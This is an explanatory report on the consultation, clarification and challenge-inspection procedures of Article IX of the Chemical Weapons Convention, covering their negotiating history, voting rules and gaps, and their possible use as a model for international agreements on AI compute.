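# Clarification and consultation under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its use as a model for AI compute agreements

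## What is the Chemical Weapons Convention, and who deals with doubts about compliance?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members, called States Parties, to destroy any they have. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, and by 2018 it had 193 members, nearly every country in the world. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the Convention. Article IX sets out what a State Party may do when it suspects that another is not complying, or when it does not understand what the other is doing.

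Under Article I of the Convention, each State Party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. The older Geneva Protocol of 1925 left states free to own these weapons, and the reservations that states attached to it turned it largely into a promise not to use them first, as Ralf Trapp explains in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019). Trapp is a chemist who advised the Convention's negotiators and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years.

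The last declared stockpiles were destroyed in July 2023, the Director-General told the OPCW's governing body in an *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (OPCW, 2023). That did not account for undeclared weapons. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that the former Assad government had never reported, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

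### Why purpose decides what counts as a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden substances. The OPCW's text of Article II defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form one), is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a purpose that the Convention permits and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

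Chlorine shows why the drafters chose this criterion. Industry uses chlorine all over the world, and armed forces have recently used it as a weapon, as the OPCW notes in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. The treaty could not sensibly ban chlorine or safely exempt it. The criterion also keeps the treaty from going out of date because, as Trapp observes, it covers chemicals that nobody has yet made. The Convention's three Schedules list chemicals that states must report and open to inspection, but an unlisted chemical such as chlorine can still be a weapon.

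This design leaves room for ambiguity, because outsiders can't see intent and have to infer it from things they can see or count. Quantity is sometimes enough to go on. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. Often, though, the evidence fits both an innocent and a guilty explanation, as with a new storage tank at a fertiliser plant or an unusual purchase of a precursor. Trapp contrasts this with nuclear safeguards, where inspectors can keep something close to an audited account of the material. In chemistry, inspectors have to rely mostly on risk assessment and spot checks.

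Doubts about compliance can concern the law as well as the facts. Trapp imagines a citizen of a State Party who joins an insurgency abroad and uses a chemical weapon there. The state may have failed to pass the necessary law, or passed it but been unable to enforce it beyond its borders. Either failure differs from ordering the attack, but the Convention has no scale for ranking their severity. Other governments must decide for themselves how serious the problem is and whether to raise it formally. The drafters allowed for this by making the Article IX procedure cover ambiguous situations too, so a State Party can invoke it without alleging a violation.

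### Who does what

The duties fall first on the States Parties. Each has a National Authority, an office that carries out the Convention at home and deals with the OPCW. Each also submits declarations, which are formal reports of its relevant chemicals and facilities. The first is due within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for that state, and reports on its chemical industry follow every year. In a routine inspection, OPCW inspectors visit a declared site and check whether the buildings, records and samples match what the state reported. A state can also invite OPCW experts for a technical assistance visit, for instance to analyse samples independently. Governments exchange formal questions and answers by note verbale, an unsigned diplomatic message written in the third person. Clarification requests under Article IX usually take this form.

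Article VIII of the Convention creates three organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties ("the Conference"), in which every member has a seat and one vote. It meets once a year, and any member can request a special session with the support of a third of the membership. On matters of substance, the Conference tries to reach consensus. If that fails, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours and seeks a compromise. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

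The Executive Council ("the Council") oversees compliance day to day. The Conference elects its 41 members by region for two-year terms: ten from Western Europe and other states (including the United States), nine each from Africa and Asia, seven from Latin America and the Caribbean, and five from Eastern Europe. The last seat alternates between Asia and the Latin American and Caribbean region. As a rule, sixteen seats go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the big producers are seldom off the Council for long.

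The Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28, to make a decision of substance, and 21 votes to make a procedural one. Because these thresholds are based on the full membership, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a decision of substance by not voting. The Conference does not count abstentions. The Council's rule is deliberately different for a challenge inspection, the short-notice inspection that one state can demand in another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it.

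The drafters preferred voting to consensus in the Council because possible violations call for quick decisions. According to the legal commentary that Trapp cites, requiring consensus could easily have let a few states block such decisions. In practice, the Council has still generally been guided by consensus, as the OPCW acknowledges on its page about the *Executive Council*, and this restores some of those states' power to block decisions.

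The third organ is the Technical Secretariat ("the Secretariat"), the OPCW's permanent staff, including its inspectors. The Conference appoints the Secretariat's head, the Director-General, on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. Sabrina Dallafior held the post in November 2026. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. If a doubt about compliance arises in the Secretariat's verification work, and consultations with the state concerned do not resolve it, Article VIII requires the Secretariat to inform the Council. Governments can also bring doubts to the Council, using the procedure in Article IX.

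### Asking, establishing facts, judging and punishing

The Convention treats four acts separately: asking a state for an explanation, establishing the facts, finding that the state has broken the treaty, and imposing consequences. People tend to conflate them in public arguments about chemical weapons.

A state needs only a doubt about another state's compliance to ask for clarification, and asking doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion. The state that answers gives its own account of its conduct. This can quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but it is weaker evidence when the suspicion is that the state is lying.

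Establishing facts means getting evidence that does not depend on that state's word. Trapp explains that inspectors cannot measure "compliance", so they have to translate the legal question into technical ones, such as whether a soil sample contains a nerve agent or its breakdown products. The result has to be reproducible within a known margin of error and bear directly on the legal question. Even good evidence may not identify who was responsible. According to a factsheet by the International Peace Institute (2017), a research organisation in New York, what inspectors have to establish depends on the type of investigation. When a state requests a challenge inspection over an alleged attack, they examine whether a particular State Party used the weapon. When a victim state asks for assistance under Article X, which provides help against chemical attack, they need only establish whether anyone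 used one. The inspectors do not recommend how to hold anyone accountable in either case.

Finding a violation is a political and legal judgement, and the Convention is vague about who makes it. Some negotiators insisted that each State Party would judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power. Article IX supports the inference in at least one situation, since after a challenge inspection the Council must address whether any non-compliance has occurred. The inference is fair, but a government can still announce its own verdict without waiting for the Council, and the accused state can still reply that no competent body has found a violation.

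Article XII of the Convention sets out the consequences of non-compliance. Usually, the Executive Council first asks the state to put matters right by a set date. If the state fails to do so, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights and privileges until it complies. Where prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the States Parties, but not the use of force, which remains a matter for the United Nations Security Council. The Conference must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Executive Council must do so directly when a case is both grave and urgent. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto in the Security Council. Article VIII forbids depriving a State Party of its membership.

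The OPCW's members have rarely suspended a state's rights. They took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, after investigators had found that its forces repeatedly used poison gas, and this was the first sanction of its kind against a member, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Reuters, in *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), called the measure largely symbolic, though it did send a political signal. Syria opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors only after the Assad government fell, and the Council restored its voting rights in July 2026.

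Article IX is mainly for the first two of these acts, asking and establishing facts. It involves some judgement when the Council reviews an inspection report, and it can lead to action under Article XII, but a clarification request does not itself begin a formal judgement of another state's compliance.

### The steps of Article IX

Article IX begins with a general duty to consult and cooperate, and then offers several procedures.

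| Procedure | Who acts | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral route (paragraph 2) | One State Party sends a clarification request to another | An answer, with an explanation of how it resolves the doubt |
| Help from the Council (paragraph 3) | A State Party asks the Council to assist in clarifying a situation | Relevant information that the Council already holds |
| Council route (paragraph 4) | A State Party asks the Council to obtain clarification from another | An answer through the Council, then, if the asking state finds it inadequate, a further request, possibly a report by experts, and a special session of the Council |
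| Clearing one's own name (paragraph 5) | A State Party under suspicion asks the Council to clarify its situation | Whatever assistance the Council considers appropriate |
| Special session of the Conference (paragraph 7) | A State Party whose doubt persists, or is urgent, requests a session | A discussion among all members, who may recommend measures |
| Challenge inspection (paragraphs 8 to 25) | A State Party asks for an inspection of any place in another | A factual report by OPCW inspectors, which the Council reviews |

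States do not have to take these steps in order. They should first try to settle a doubt between themselves "whenever possible", but any State Party can request a challenge inspection at any point without having done so.

People who design agreements on artificial intelligence are interested in this procedure because the purpose of AI compute is similarly hard to judge. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. A data centre can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, on the same hardware, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which it is doing. If states agreed to declare their computing capacity and limit some uses of it, one state's declaration would sooner or later conflict with another's satellite images or records of chip sales. Many of these mismatches would probably be innocent.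 Governments would need a way to ask about them without making an accusation, and a way to answer without revealing commercial or military secrets to a rival. Article IX is an attempt to provide this, and has been in force for nearly three decades.

At least one draft treaty on AI already copies it. The draft is published with a commentary on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* (If Anyone Builds It) says the draft borrows from Articles IX, XII and XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the last of which covers the settlement of disputes. The drafters cut the time for an answer from ten days to five because digital developments can spread so quickly, and they say that even five may be too long.

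## What must a state do when it is asked to explain itself, and by when?

Under Article IX, a State Party must answer a clarification request within ten days, whether the request comes directly from another state or through the Council. These are the firmest duties in paragraphs 1 to 7. Most of the later steps open to a state that is not satisfied with the answer have no deadline, and some depend on the votes of other governments. The AI treaty shortens Article IX's ten-day limit to five days.

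Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention opens with a duty so general that it is hard to break. States Parties "shall consult and cooperate" on any matter related to the treaty's purpose or implementation, directly, through the OPCW, or through other international procedures, including those of the United Nations. Paragraph 1 sets no deadline and no test of whether a state has consulted enough. The specific duties begin in paragraph 2, and even these are mild by the standards of arms control. Meier and Kelle (2021) call consultation and clarification requests the "softest instrument" in the Convention for dealing with doubts about compliance.

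### The bilateral route

Under paragraph 2, States Parties "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve a doubt by consulting each other and exchanging information. This is a recommendation, but answering a clarification request is a duty. A state that receives a request "shall" reply as soon as possible, and no later than ten days after the request, with enough information to answer the doubt and an explanation of how that information resolves the matter.

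Because a state must explain the information it provides, it can't meet its duty just by sending documents and leaving the other side to make sense of them. If a government asks about a new storage tank at a neighbour's fertiliser plant, for example, an invoice for the tank would not be enough. The neighbour would have to say what the tank holds and why its size and position fit that use.

The asking state has much less to do, since it only has to believe that something causes a doubt. It need not present evidence, whereas a state that wants a challenge inspection has to supply the information behind its concern. Paragraph 2 also gives the other state no right to refuse because the doubt seems unreasonable. These light requirements suit a procedure meant for honest misunderstandings, but they also make it easy to ask in bad faith. The main safeguard is in Article VIII, which lets the Council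 take up abuses of treaty rights in general.

Paragraph 2 also leaves any two or more states free to arrange inspections, or any other procedure, by mutual consent. Bernauer's guide to the negotiations, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), pointed out that they could agree to more searching checks than the Convention provides. The United States and Russia had a bilateral agreement on destroying their chemical weapons, with its own provisions for resolving concerns. The US government's official commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, explains that paragraph 2 neither changes such provisions nor is overridden by them. An arrangement between states can't reduce any state's rights under the Convention, so a third state that distrusts the result can still ask its own questions.

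### The Council route

A state can instead send its request through the Council under paragraph 4, either after a poor answer on the bilateral route or straight away. The Council must forward the request through the Director-General within 24 hours of receiving it. The state concerned must then answer within ten days of receiving the request. The Council takes note of the answer and forwards it to the requesting state within another 24 hours.

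At this stage the Council does little more than pass messages between states. It has no power to reject or reword a request, and its 41 member governments could hardly debate one in 24 hours anyway. When the Council takes note of an answer, it acknowledges receipt without endorsing the contents.

Going through the Council makes a request more public, because paragraph 6 requires the Council to inform all States Parties about any request for clarification. A government that would dismiss a question from one neighbour may be more careful when the whole membership knows about it. Paragraph 6 sets no deadline, and it covers the request but not the answer. Its wording is broad enough to include bilateral requests, but it is unclear whether it does. Paragraph 2 does not oblige the asking state to tell the Council, so two governments can keep a bilateral exchange private if neither of them reports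 it.

If the asking state finds the answer inadequate, it has the right to have the Council seek further clarification. To get it, the Council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts from the Secretariat, or from elsewhere if the Secretariat lacks suitable people. The experts examine "all available information and data" and send the Council a factual report. If the asking state is still not satisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, in which other states involved in the matter can take part even if they have no seat on the Council. The Council then considers the matter and may recommend any measure it thinks would resolve it.

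The asking state has a right to put its question again, but the Council decides whether to call for experts. Article IX sets no special majority for this decision, so the usual voting rules apply. If members disagree about whether a decision is one of substance or procedure, it counts as substance unless two thirds of the whole Council decide otherwise. Opponents of an expert group could therefore insist on 28 votes, the two-thirds majority needed for matters of substance. A recommendation at the special session would presumably need 28 votes too. If the suspected state has a seat on the Council, nothing in paragraphs 1 to 7 stops it from voting on its own case. Article IX excludes both sides only from the vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection.

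### Asking the Council what it knows, and asking it to clear one's name

Under paragraph 3, a State Party can ask the Council to help clarify an ambiguous situation, and the Council must then provide appropriate information that it already holds. The Council has no deadline for answering and no duty to gather new information, and the suspected state doesn't have to do anything. A government might use this to find out whether others have already settled the point that worries it. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* adds that the Council must follow the Convention's annex on confidential information when it answers. That may exclude much of what the asking state most wants to see, such as details of a rival's chemical plants.

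Under paragraph 5, a State Party that others suspect can ask the Council to clarify its situation, and the Council must respond with "such assistance as appropriate". This right covers any situation that has raised a concern about the state's compliance, so a government could use it after accusations in a newspaper or a speech, before anyone had sent it a formal question. In the US commentary, this is a narrower right, a counterpart to paragraph 4 for a state that has received a clarification request. Paragraph 5 does not require the accusers to produce their evidence or the Council to reach a conclusion, so a state that wanted to clear its name could gain very little.

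### Taking the matter to the Conference

Paragraph 7 lets a state ask for a special session of the Conference if its doubt remains 60 days after it submitted its request to the Council. The state can ask at once if it believes the matter is urgent. Nobody checks whether it is, so the 60-day wait is easier to avoid than it appears.

The main obstacle to calling a special session of the Conference is that Article VIII requires the support of one third of the members, or 65 of 193. Article VIII does not make clear whether the requesting state counts toward the 65. If enough members support the request, the session must meet within 30 days of the Director-General receiving it, unless the request specifies another time.

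A government with a well-founded doubt but few allies may therefore be unable to put it before a special session, however long it waits. Its only other route is through the Council, which can request a special session of the Conference without gathering supporters. But the Council would have to agree to do so, and a state with few allies would probably lose that vote.

At the session, the Conference considers the matter and, like the Council, may recommend any measure it deems appropriate.

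### A calendar for a request made on 1 March

Suppose a state decides on 1 March to ask about an unexplained chemical purchase. It can go straight to the Council, or it can ask the other state directly, wait the full ten days and turn to the Council the day after the deadline. The table gives the latest date for each step, assuming that every message arrives the day it is sent and that each body uses all the time it has.

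| Step | Council route from 1 March | Bilateral route from 1 March, Council route from 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| State answers the bilateral request | Does not apply | 11 March |
| Council forwards the request | 2 March | 13 March |
| State answers the Council | 12 March | 23 March |
| Council passes on the answer | 13 March | 24 March |
| Further clarification, expert report and special session of the Council | No deadline | No deadline |
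| The 60 days end | 30 April | 11 May |
| Special session of the Conference meets, if the state requests it the next day | 31 May | 11 June |

A state that goes straight to the Council could wait 91 days for the Conference to meet. If it tries bilateral talks first, it could wait 102 days, because the 60 days start only when it makes its request to the Council. If a state calls the matter urgent and has its supporters ready on 1 March, the Conference must meet by 31 March.

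The ten-day deadline also runs from the request itself on the bilateral route, but from the answering state's receipt of the request on the Council route. Read literally, a state loses time if a note verbale takes two days to reach the right ministry, but only when the note comes directly from another government. The Convention does not provide for extensions on either route. A state that needs longer, perhaps to finish a laboratory analysis, would have to send what it has by the tenth day and follow up later.

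The steps with deadlines take up at most 12 of the 60 days. The other 48 are for the second round of questions, the experts and the Council's special session, and the Convention does not divide them up.

### How the negotiators arrived at these rules

Governments negotiated the Convention in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In 1984 they agreed on the structure of a joint draft, known as the rolling text, which they revised from year to year. According to Bernauer, they took most of the provisions on consultation and clarification almost unchanged from a draft convention the United States proposed in 1984. Article IX was meant to be a "safety net" for problems that routine inspections could not resolve, and clarification was its least intrusive part.

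The clarification procedure was also easier to negotiate than inspections, probably because it is easier for states to promise to answer questions than to promise to let inspectors in. The rolling text of August 1989, which Bernauer reprints, already contained every step of the Council route, but the inspections section of the same article contained only a note that delegations still had to write it. A Conference on Disarmament list of settled points has the clarification procedure as agreed and challenge inspections as agreed only in part.

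The 1989 rolling text left blank the number of days for a bilateral answer. On the Council route a state would have had seven days to answer, and a state could turn to the Conference after two months. By June 1992, when the chairman of the negotiating committee issued the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), the limit was ten days on both routes, and the two months had become 60 days. The draft gives no reasons for the new figures. In the next version, the Conference on Disarmament's August 1992 draft, paragraphs 1 to 7 are the same as in the treaty today. Ten days was evidently a negotiated figure. Nothing in the drafts ties it to how long a chemical plant needs to find its records or how long a violator needs to hide something, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it.

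Other changes were substantive. The 1989 text used "shall" to require states to make every possible effort to resolve doubts between themselves. By June 1992 this had been weakened to "should, whenever possible", and the sentence opened with a clause protecting the right to a challenge inspection. The most likely reason is that a strict duty to talk first would have let a guilty state delay inspectors by demanding more talks.

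The negotiators also rewrote the Council's duty in paragraph 3. The 1989 text required the Council to provide information that could "dispel such doubts", which seemed to assume that the doubts would always prove groundless. The final wording covers information "relevant to such a concern", including information that strengthens it.

Under the 1989 text, the Council would have set up the expert group. Later drafts gave that task to the Director-General, who was to draw first on the Secretariat's own staff. The United States had wanted diplomats to play a larger role in fact-finding. It proposed that a panel of representatives from five states, always including the United States and the Soviet Union, take charge of inquiries. Most other delegations objected that such a panel would discriminate between members, and the treaty does not include one.

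In 1989, negotiators had not yet settled how much support a state would need to call a special session. The options in the rolling text were to let any one state call it, to require five to ten supporters, or to require the support of a third of the members. Bernauer reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both appeared to favour letting any state call a session alone. The negotiators chose the one-third requirement, the most demanding option, so even a superpower now needs dozens of supporters.

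### Where the text leaves gaps

The most important gap in practice is that Article IX sets no deadline for answering a request for further clarification. Paragraph 4 includes a ten-day limit in the step about the original request but not in the step about the follow-up, which suggests that the limit doesn't cover follow-ups. One could argue that it does, because a follow-up is also a request for clarification made through the Council. An asking state could avoid this dispute by submitting a new clarification request with more precise questions. Article IX doesn't limit the number of requests, and a new one would plainly start a new ten-day period.

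The experts have no deadline either. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* acknowledges this and adds that their report would have to arrive within the 60 days to be effective.

Lack of access is a more serious problem for the experts than lack of time. They examine information that is already available, and Article IX gives them no right to enter a site, take samples, interview anyone or demand documents. If the suspected state has told the Council nothing useful, they have only its declarations, earlier inspection reports and whatever other governments choose to share. They could catch a state whose answer contradicts its past declarations, but they would be much less useful against one that had kept its story consistent. The asking state needs an invitation or a challenge inspection to see the site itself.

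Nobody is assigned to judge whether an answer is "sufficient". On the bilateral route, the two states can disagree about this indefinitely. On the Council route, the asking state's dissatisfaction is enough to open the next step, but it does not oblige anyone to agree. The standard may also be lower on the Council route, because paragraph 2 requires sufficient information and an explanation, while paragraph 4 requires only "the clarification". It would be odd if states owed the Council less than they owed each other, so the fuller standard is probably the better reading for both. A disagreement about the standard would be a dispute over the treaty's interpretation. Under Article XIV, as worded in the Conference on Disarmament draft of June 1992, the parties would have to begin by consulting each other again.

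A state might also not answer. Paragraph 4 applies when the asking state finds a clarification inadequate. Most governments would surely treat silence as inadequate, although a literal reading could limit the paragraph to clarifications that were actually sent. Paragraph 7 avoids this problem because it applies whenever a doubt is unresolved. Silence after the tenth day would still breach the treaty, but Article IX sets no penalty for it. The Council would have to use its general powers under Article VIII and ask the state to put matters right by a set date.

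Paragraph 2 does not specify what the asking state may do with the answer, either in the two 1992 drafts or in the treaty. In the June draft, the duty of secrecy in Article VII protects information that a state receives in confidence from the OPCW, so its wording does not cover an answer sent directly from one government to another. A government that wanted to reveal something sensitive to clear itself would have to negotiate terms with the asking state first, within the ten days, or use the Council route and accept that every member would hear of the request.

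The negotiators argued most about the last gap, the lack of any rule on who decides that a state has broken the treaty. In the 1980s the United States wanted an explicit ban on any vote about compliance. Bernauer explains that the United States and most Western and Socialist countries saw compliance as a matter of national security, mostly between two states, and thought the Conference could never be an impartial court. They argued that if it voted that no violation had occurred, a state with contrary intelligence would find it hard to justify leaving the treaty. Bernauer saw that this argument could also support the opposite conclusion, because a powerful state might leave anyway if it felt that the others were ignoring its security, which would weaken the treaty. Most members of the Group of 21, mainly non-aligned countries, wanted the organisation to decide, and few delegations were willing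 to write the American ban into the text.

The negotiators left out the ban, but they also did not expressly give the Council the power to rule on compliance. In its *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the US government denies that the Council has this power. It maintains that the Council may "address" concerns about compliance without deciding whether a violation has occurred, and that even a "case of non-compliance" under Article VIII means only that one State Party has concluded that another is not complying. The negotiating record gives this reading some support, but the reading can't settle the question because it comes from the government that had argued for this outcome. A Council majority that wanted to declare an answer false and the treaty broken could probably find wording that did so. The state concerned would reply that the Council had exceeded its powers, and could quote the US analysis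 in its defence.

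## How does a challenge inspection work, and why do states hold back from it?

A State Party can request a challenge inspection to send OPCW inspectors to any place in another State Party, declared or not, on as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspected state must let them in, although it can negotiate over what they see. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls this the most significant aspect of the Convention. Yet no State Party had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no public record suggests that this had changed by early December 2026.

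Paragraphs 8 to 25 of Article IX set out the right to request a challenge inspection and the limits on that right. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex gives the hour-by-hour rules. The US government publishes Part X on its US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Part X covers suspicions such as secret production or storage. When the request concerns an alleged attack, inspectors follow Part XI instead.

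### The request and the notice

A state that wants an inspection can first ask the Director-General whether the Secretariat can act immediately. It then sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must specify the state to be inspected, the point of entry where the inspectors will arrive, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also list the provisions of the Convention that the other state may be breaking, describe the circumstances, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

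The requesting state can give the exact location later, as long as the Director-General has time to pass it on 12 hours before the inspectors are due. The location should be as precise as possible, with a site diagram and, if possible, coordinates to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres on the ground.

The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it contains the required information, and helps the requesting state complete it if necessary. This check covers only form, and the Director-General cannot reject a request as implausible. The Director-General then picks the smallest team that can do the job, with no nationals of the requesting state or the state to be inspected.

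The inspected state must receive the request, including the location, at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. But the request goes to the Council at the outset, so a suspected state with a seat there would learn of it immediately, though perhaps not the location.

The table shows the time limits for an undeclared site.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
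| 12 hours after the request | The Council loses its chance to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends the request and location to the inspected state |
| 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the perimeter |
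| 108 hours after arrival | The team gets access to the site |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team returns to its base | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The final report is due |

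### The argument over the perimeter

The requesting state draws a perimeter around the area that the inspectors want to examine. The perimeter must run at least ten metres outside any building and must not cut through existing security fences. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose a different perimeter.

The alternative line must contain the whole of the requested area, so the state can't use it to leave out a sensitive building, but it can gain distance and time. The state must still bring the team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of arrival, and the two sides can continue negotiating there for up to 72 hours. If they don't agree, the inspected state's line becomes final. The state must give the inspectors access within the area originally requested no later than 108 hours after their arrival, which is the sum of these two periods.

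Declared facilities have much less time. The state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival, and at most types of declared site the briefing and discussion before access can last at most three hours. Inspectors could be inside a declared chemical plant after 27 hours, but could wait four and a half days to enter an undeclared site, where a violator would be more likely to hide a weapons programme. The extra time makes some sense, because an undeclared site may be a missile base or an electronics factory with its own secrets and no experience of OPCW visits.

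Meanwhile, the inspectors try to stop evidence from leaving. Once they reach the perimeter, they can log, photograph and film vehicles going out. They can also inspect these vehicles, with the same protections for secrets that apply to the site, and take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They have no right to search people, departing personal passenger cars, or anything going in.

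### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate access place by place. Part X requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches or property rights. The state can take the measures it needs to protect national security, but it can't use these measures or the constitutional limits to hide a violation of the treaty.

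The state might remove sensitive papers, cover equipment or log off its computers. It could ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. Whenever it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and collect only relevant facts.

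One of the permitted protections could defeat the purpose of an inspection. The inspected state may restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's Schedules and their breakdown products. Such a test would miss chlorine. It would also have missed the agent that poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 if it was an unscheduled nerve agent, as the US government maintained in a statement that Meier and Kelle quote. Inspectors who suspected an unlisted substance would have to argue that the restriction was preventing them from detecting it.

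The inspection may last up to 84 hours, including nights. If the state delayed access for as long as Part X allows, the team would finish eight days after arrival.

### The report and the Council's review

The inspectors' final report contains their factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation they received. If the inspected state used its right to refuse the requesting state's observer, the report records this too. The inspected state can comment on the draft and ask the Secretariat to keep confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons internal, but the Secretariat decides whether to accept its changes. The Director-General sends the finished report to every State Party.

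The Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the Convention, whether the request fell within the Convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. Both states may take part in this review.

### Why 31 votes are needed to stop an inspection

The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to decide, and may have to do so before it knows the exact location.

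The Chemical Weapons Convention bars the requesting state and the inspected state from taking part in the Executive Council's decision on whether to block an inspection, but blocking it still takes 31 votes. If both states have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away. If neither has a seat, eleven must do so.

If the Council instead had to approve each inspection under its usual rule for matters of substance, the asking state would need 28 votes. With both parties excluded, twelve governments could defeat the request by not voting. Many governments prefer to stay out of quarrels between powerful states, so it matters a great deal that abstentions help the asking state under the actual rule.

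*Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired*, an opinion piece in The Hill, counts only 15 Council members among the 45 states that put formal questions to Russia about Navalny in 2021. If all 15 had wanted an inspection, they would have been at least 13 votes short of approving it, but they could have kept the Council from stopping it, because at most 26 members would have been left to vote against it.

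### From "anytime, anywhere" to the compromise of 1992

The United States first proposed a strict version in its draft convention of April 1984, which Vice President George H. W. Bush presented in Geneva. The draft called for short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse, an approach that became known as "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union objected, partly because the draft directed these inspections at sites that governments owned or controlled, which in a socialist economy meant nearly every site. But it accepted mandatory inspections in August 1987.

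Western governments then had to think harder about foreign inspectors at their own military bases and defence companies. By 1991, the United States supported a text that gave the inspected state more protection. The compromise dates from the Conference on Disarmament draft of August 1992.

The rules for challenge inspections are a compromise. A state can't refuse an inspection, and the state requesting one needs nobody's approval. In return, the inspected state can negotiate the perimeter and protect its secrets, and the Council can stop an abusive request. The treaty provides for inspections "anywhere without delay", but its annex allows up to 108 hours between the team's arrival and its access to the site.

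### Practice inspections and the Secretariat's readiness

Governments began holding trial challenge inspections before they had finished the treaty. Spain submitted a report on one to the Conference on Disarmament in June 1992. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had all held trials, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts in Washington.

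The British trials focused on how to protect secrets. John Walker of the Foreign Office told the workshop that some form of access had proved possible in even the most sensitive buildings, provided that the staff prepared carefully. Hosts also learned not to seem too helpful, because inspectors then felt led and became suspicious.

These trials used teams of about ten people, but a large military or industrial site could need many more. The workshop therefore worked through a fictional case in which the United States requests an inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex in an invented country. The Secretariat needs to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that fly to the country every day can each take only ten passengers per flight, and no charter or military aircraft is available, so getting the whole team there would take at least two days. In the scenario, the OPCW also has almost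 no money set aside for the inspection and would have to cut back its routine inspections to pay for it.

The Convention obliges states to arrange inspectors' entry, transport and communications in advance, but many had still not done so in 2025. According to the OPCW update, only 94 of the 193 States Parties had given the Secretariat a clearance number for unscheduled aircraft or a way to get one quickly. Fifty-one had not designated a point of entry, which every inspection request has to name. Some 144 had issued or promised inspectors two-year visas, or did not require visas, but 20 had given no usable answer. For the inspectors' radios, 107 had provided no information about frequencies. The Director-General warned that the lack of these arrangements could seriously hinder a prompt response.

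The Secretariat trains its inspectors for challenge inspections. In December 2024, 16 people attended a workshop on them, and in May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios in Slovakia with live chemical agents. Eleven new inspectors completed their initial training during the year. But inspectors can normally serve for only seven years, so the Secretariat keeps losing expertise, and nobody on the staff has carried out a real challenge inspection. In November 2024, the Conference allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, which has led to a noticeable improvement, according to the update.

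The Secretariat says it is ready, and its shortcomings would probably slow an inspection rather than prevent one. Few governments seem worried about them. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) covers the update in one sentence, which records that the Council "considered and noted" it.

### Why has nobody asked for one?

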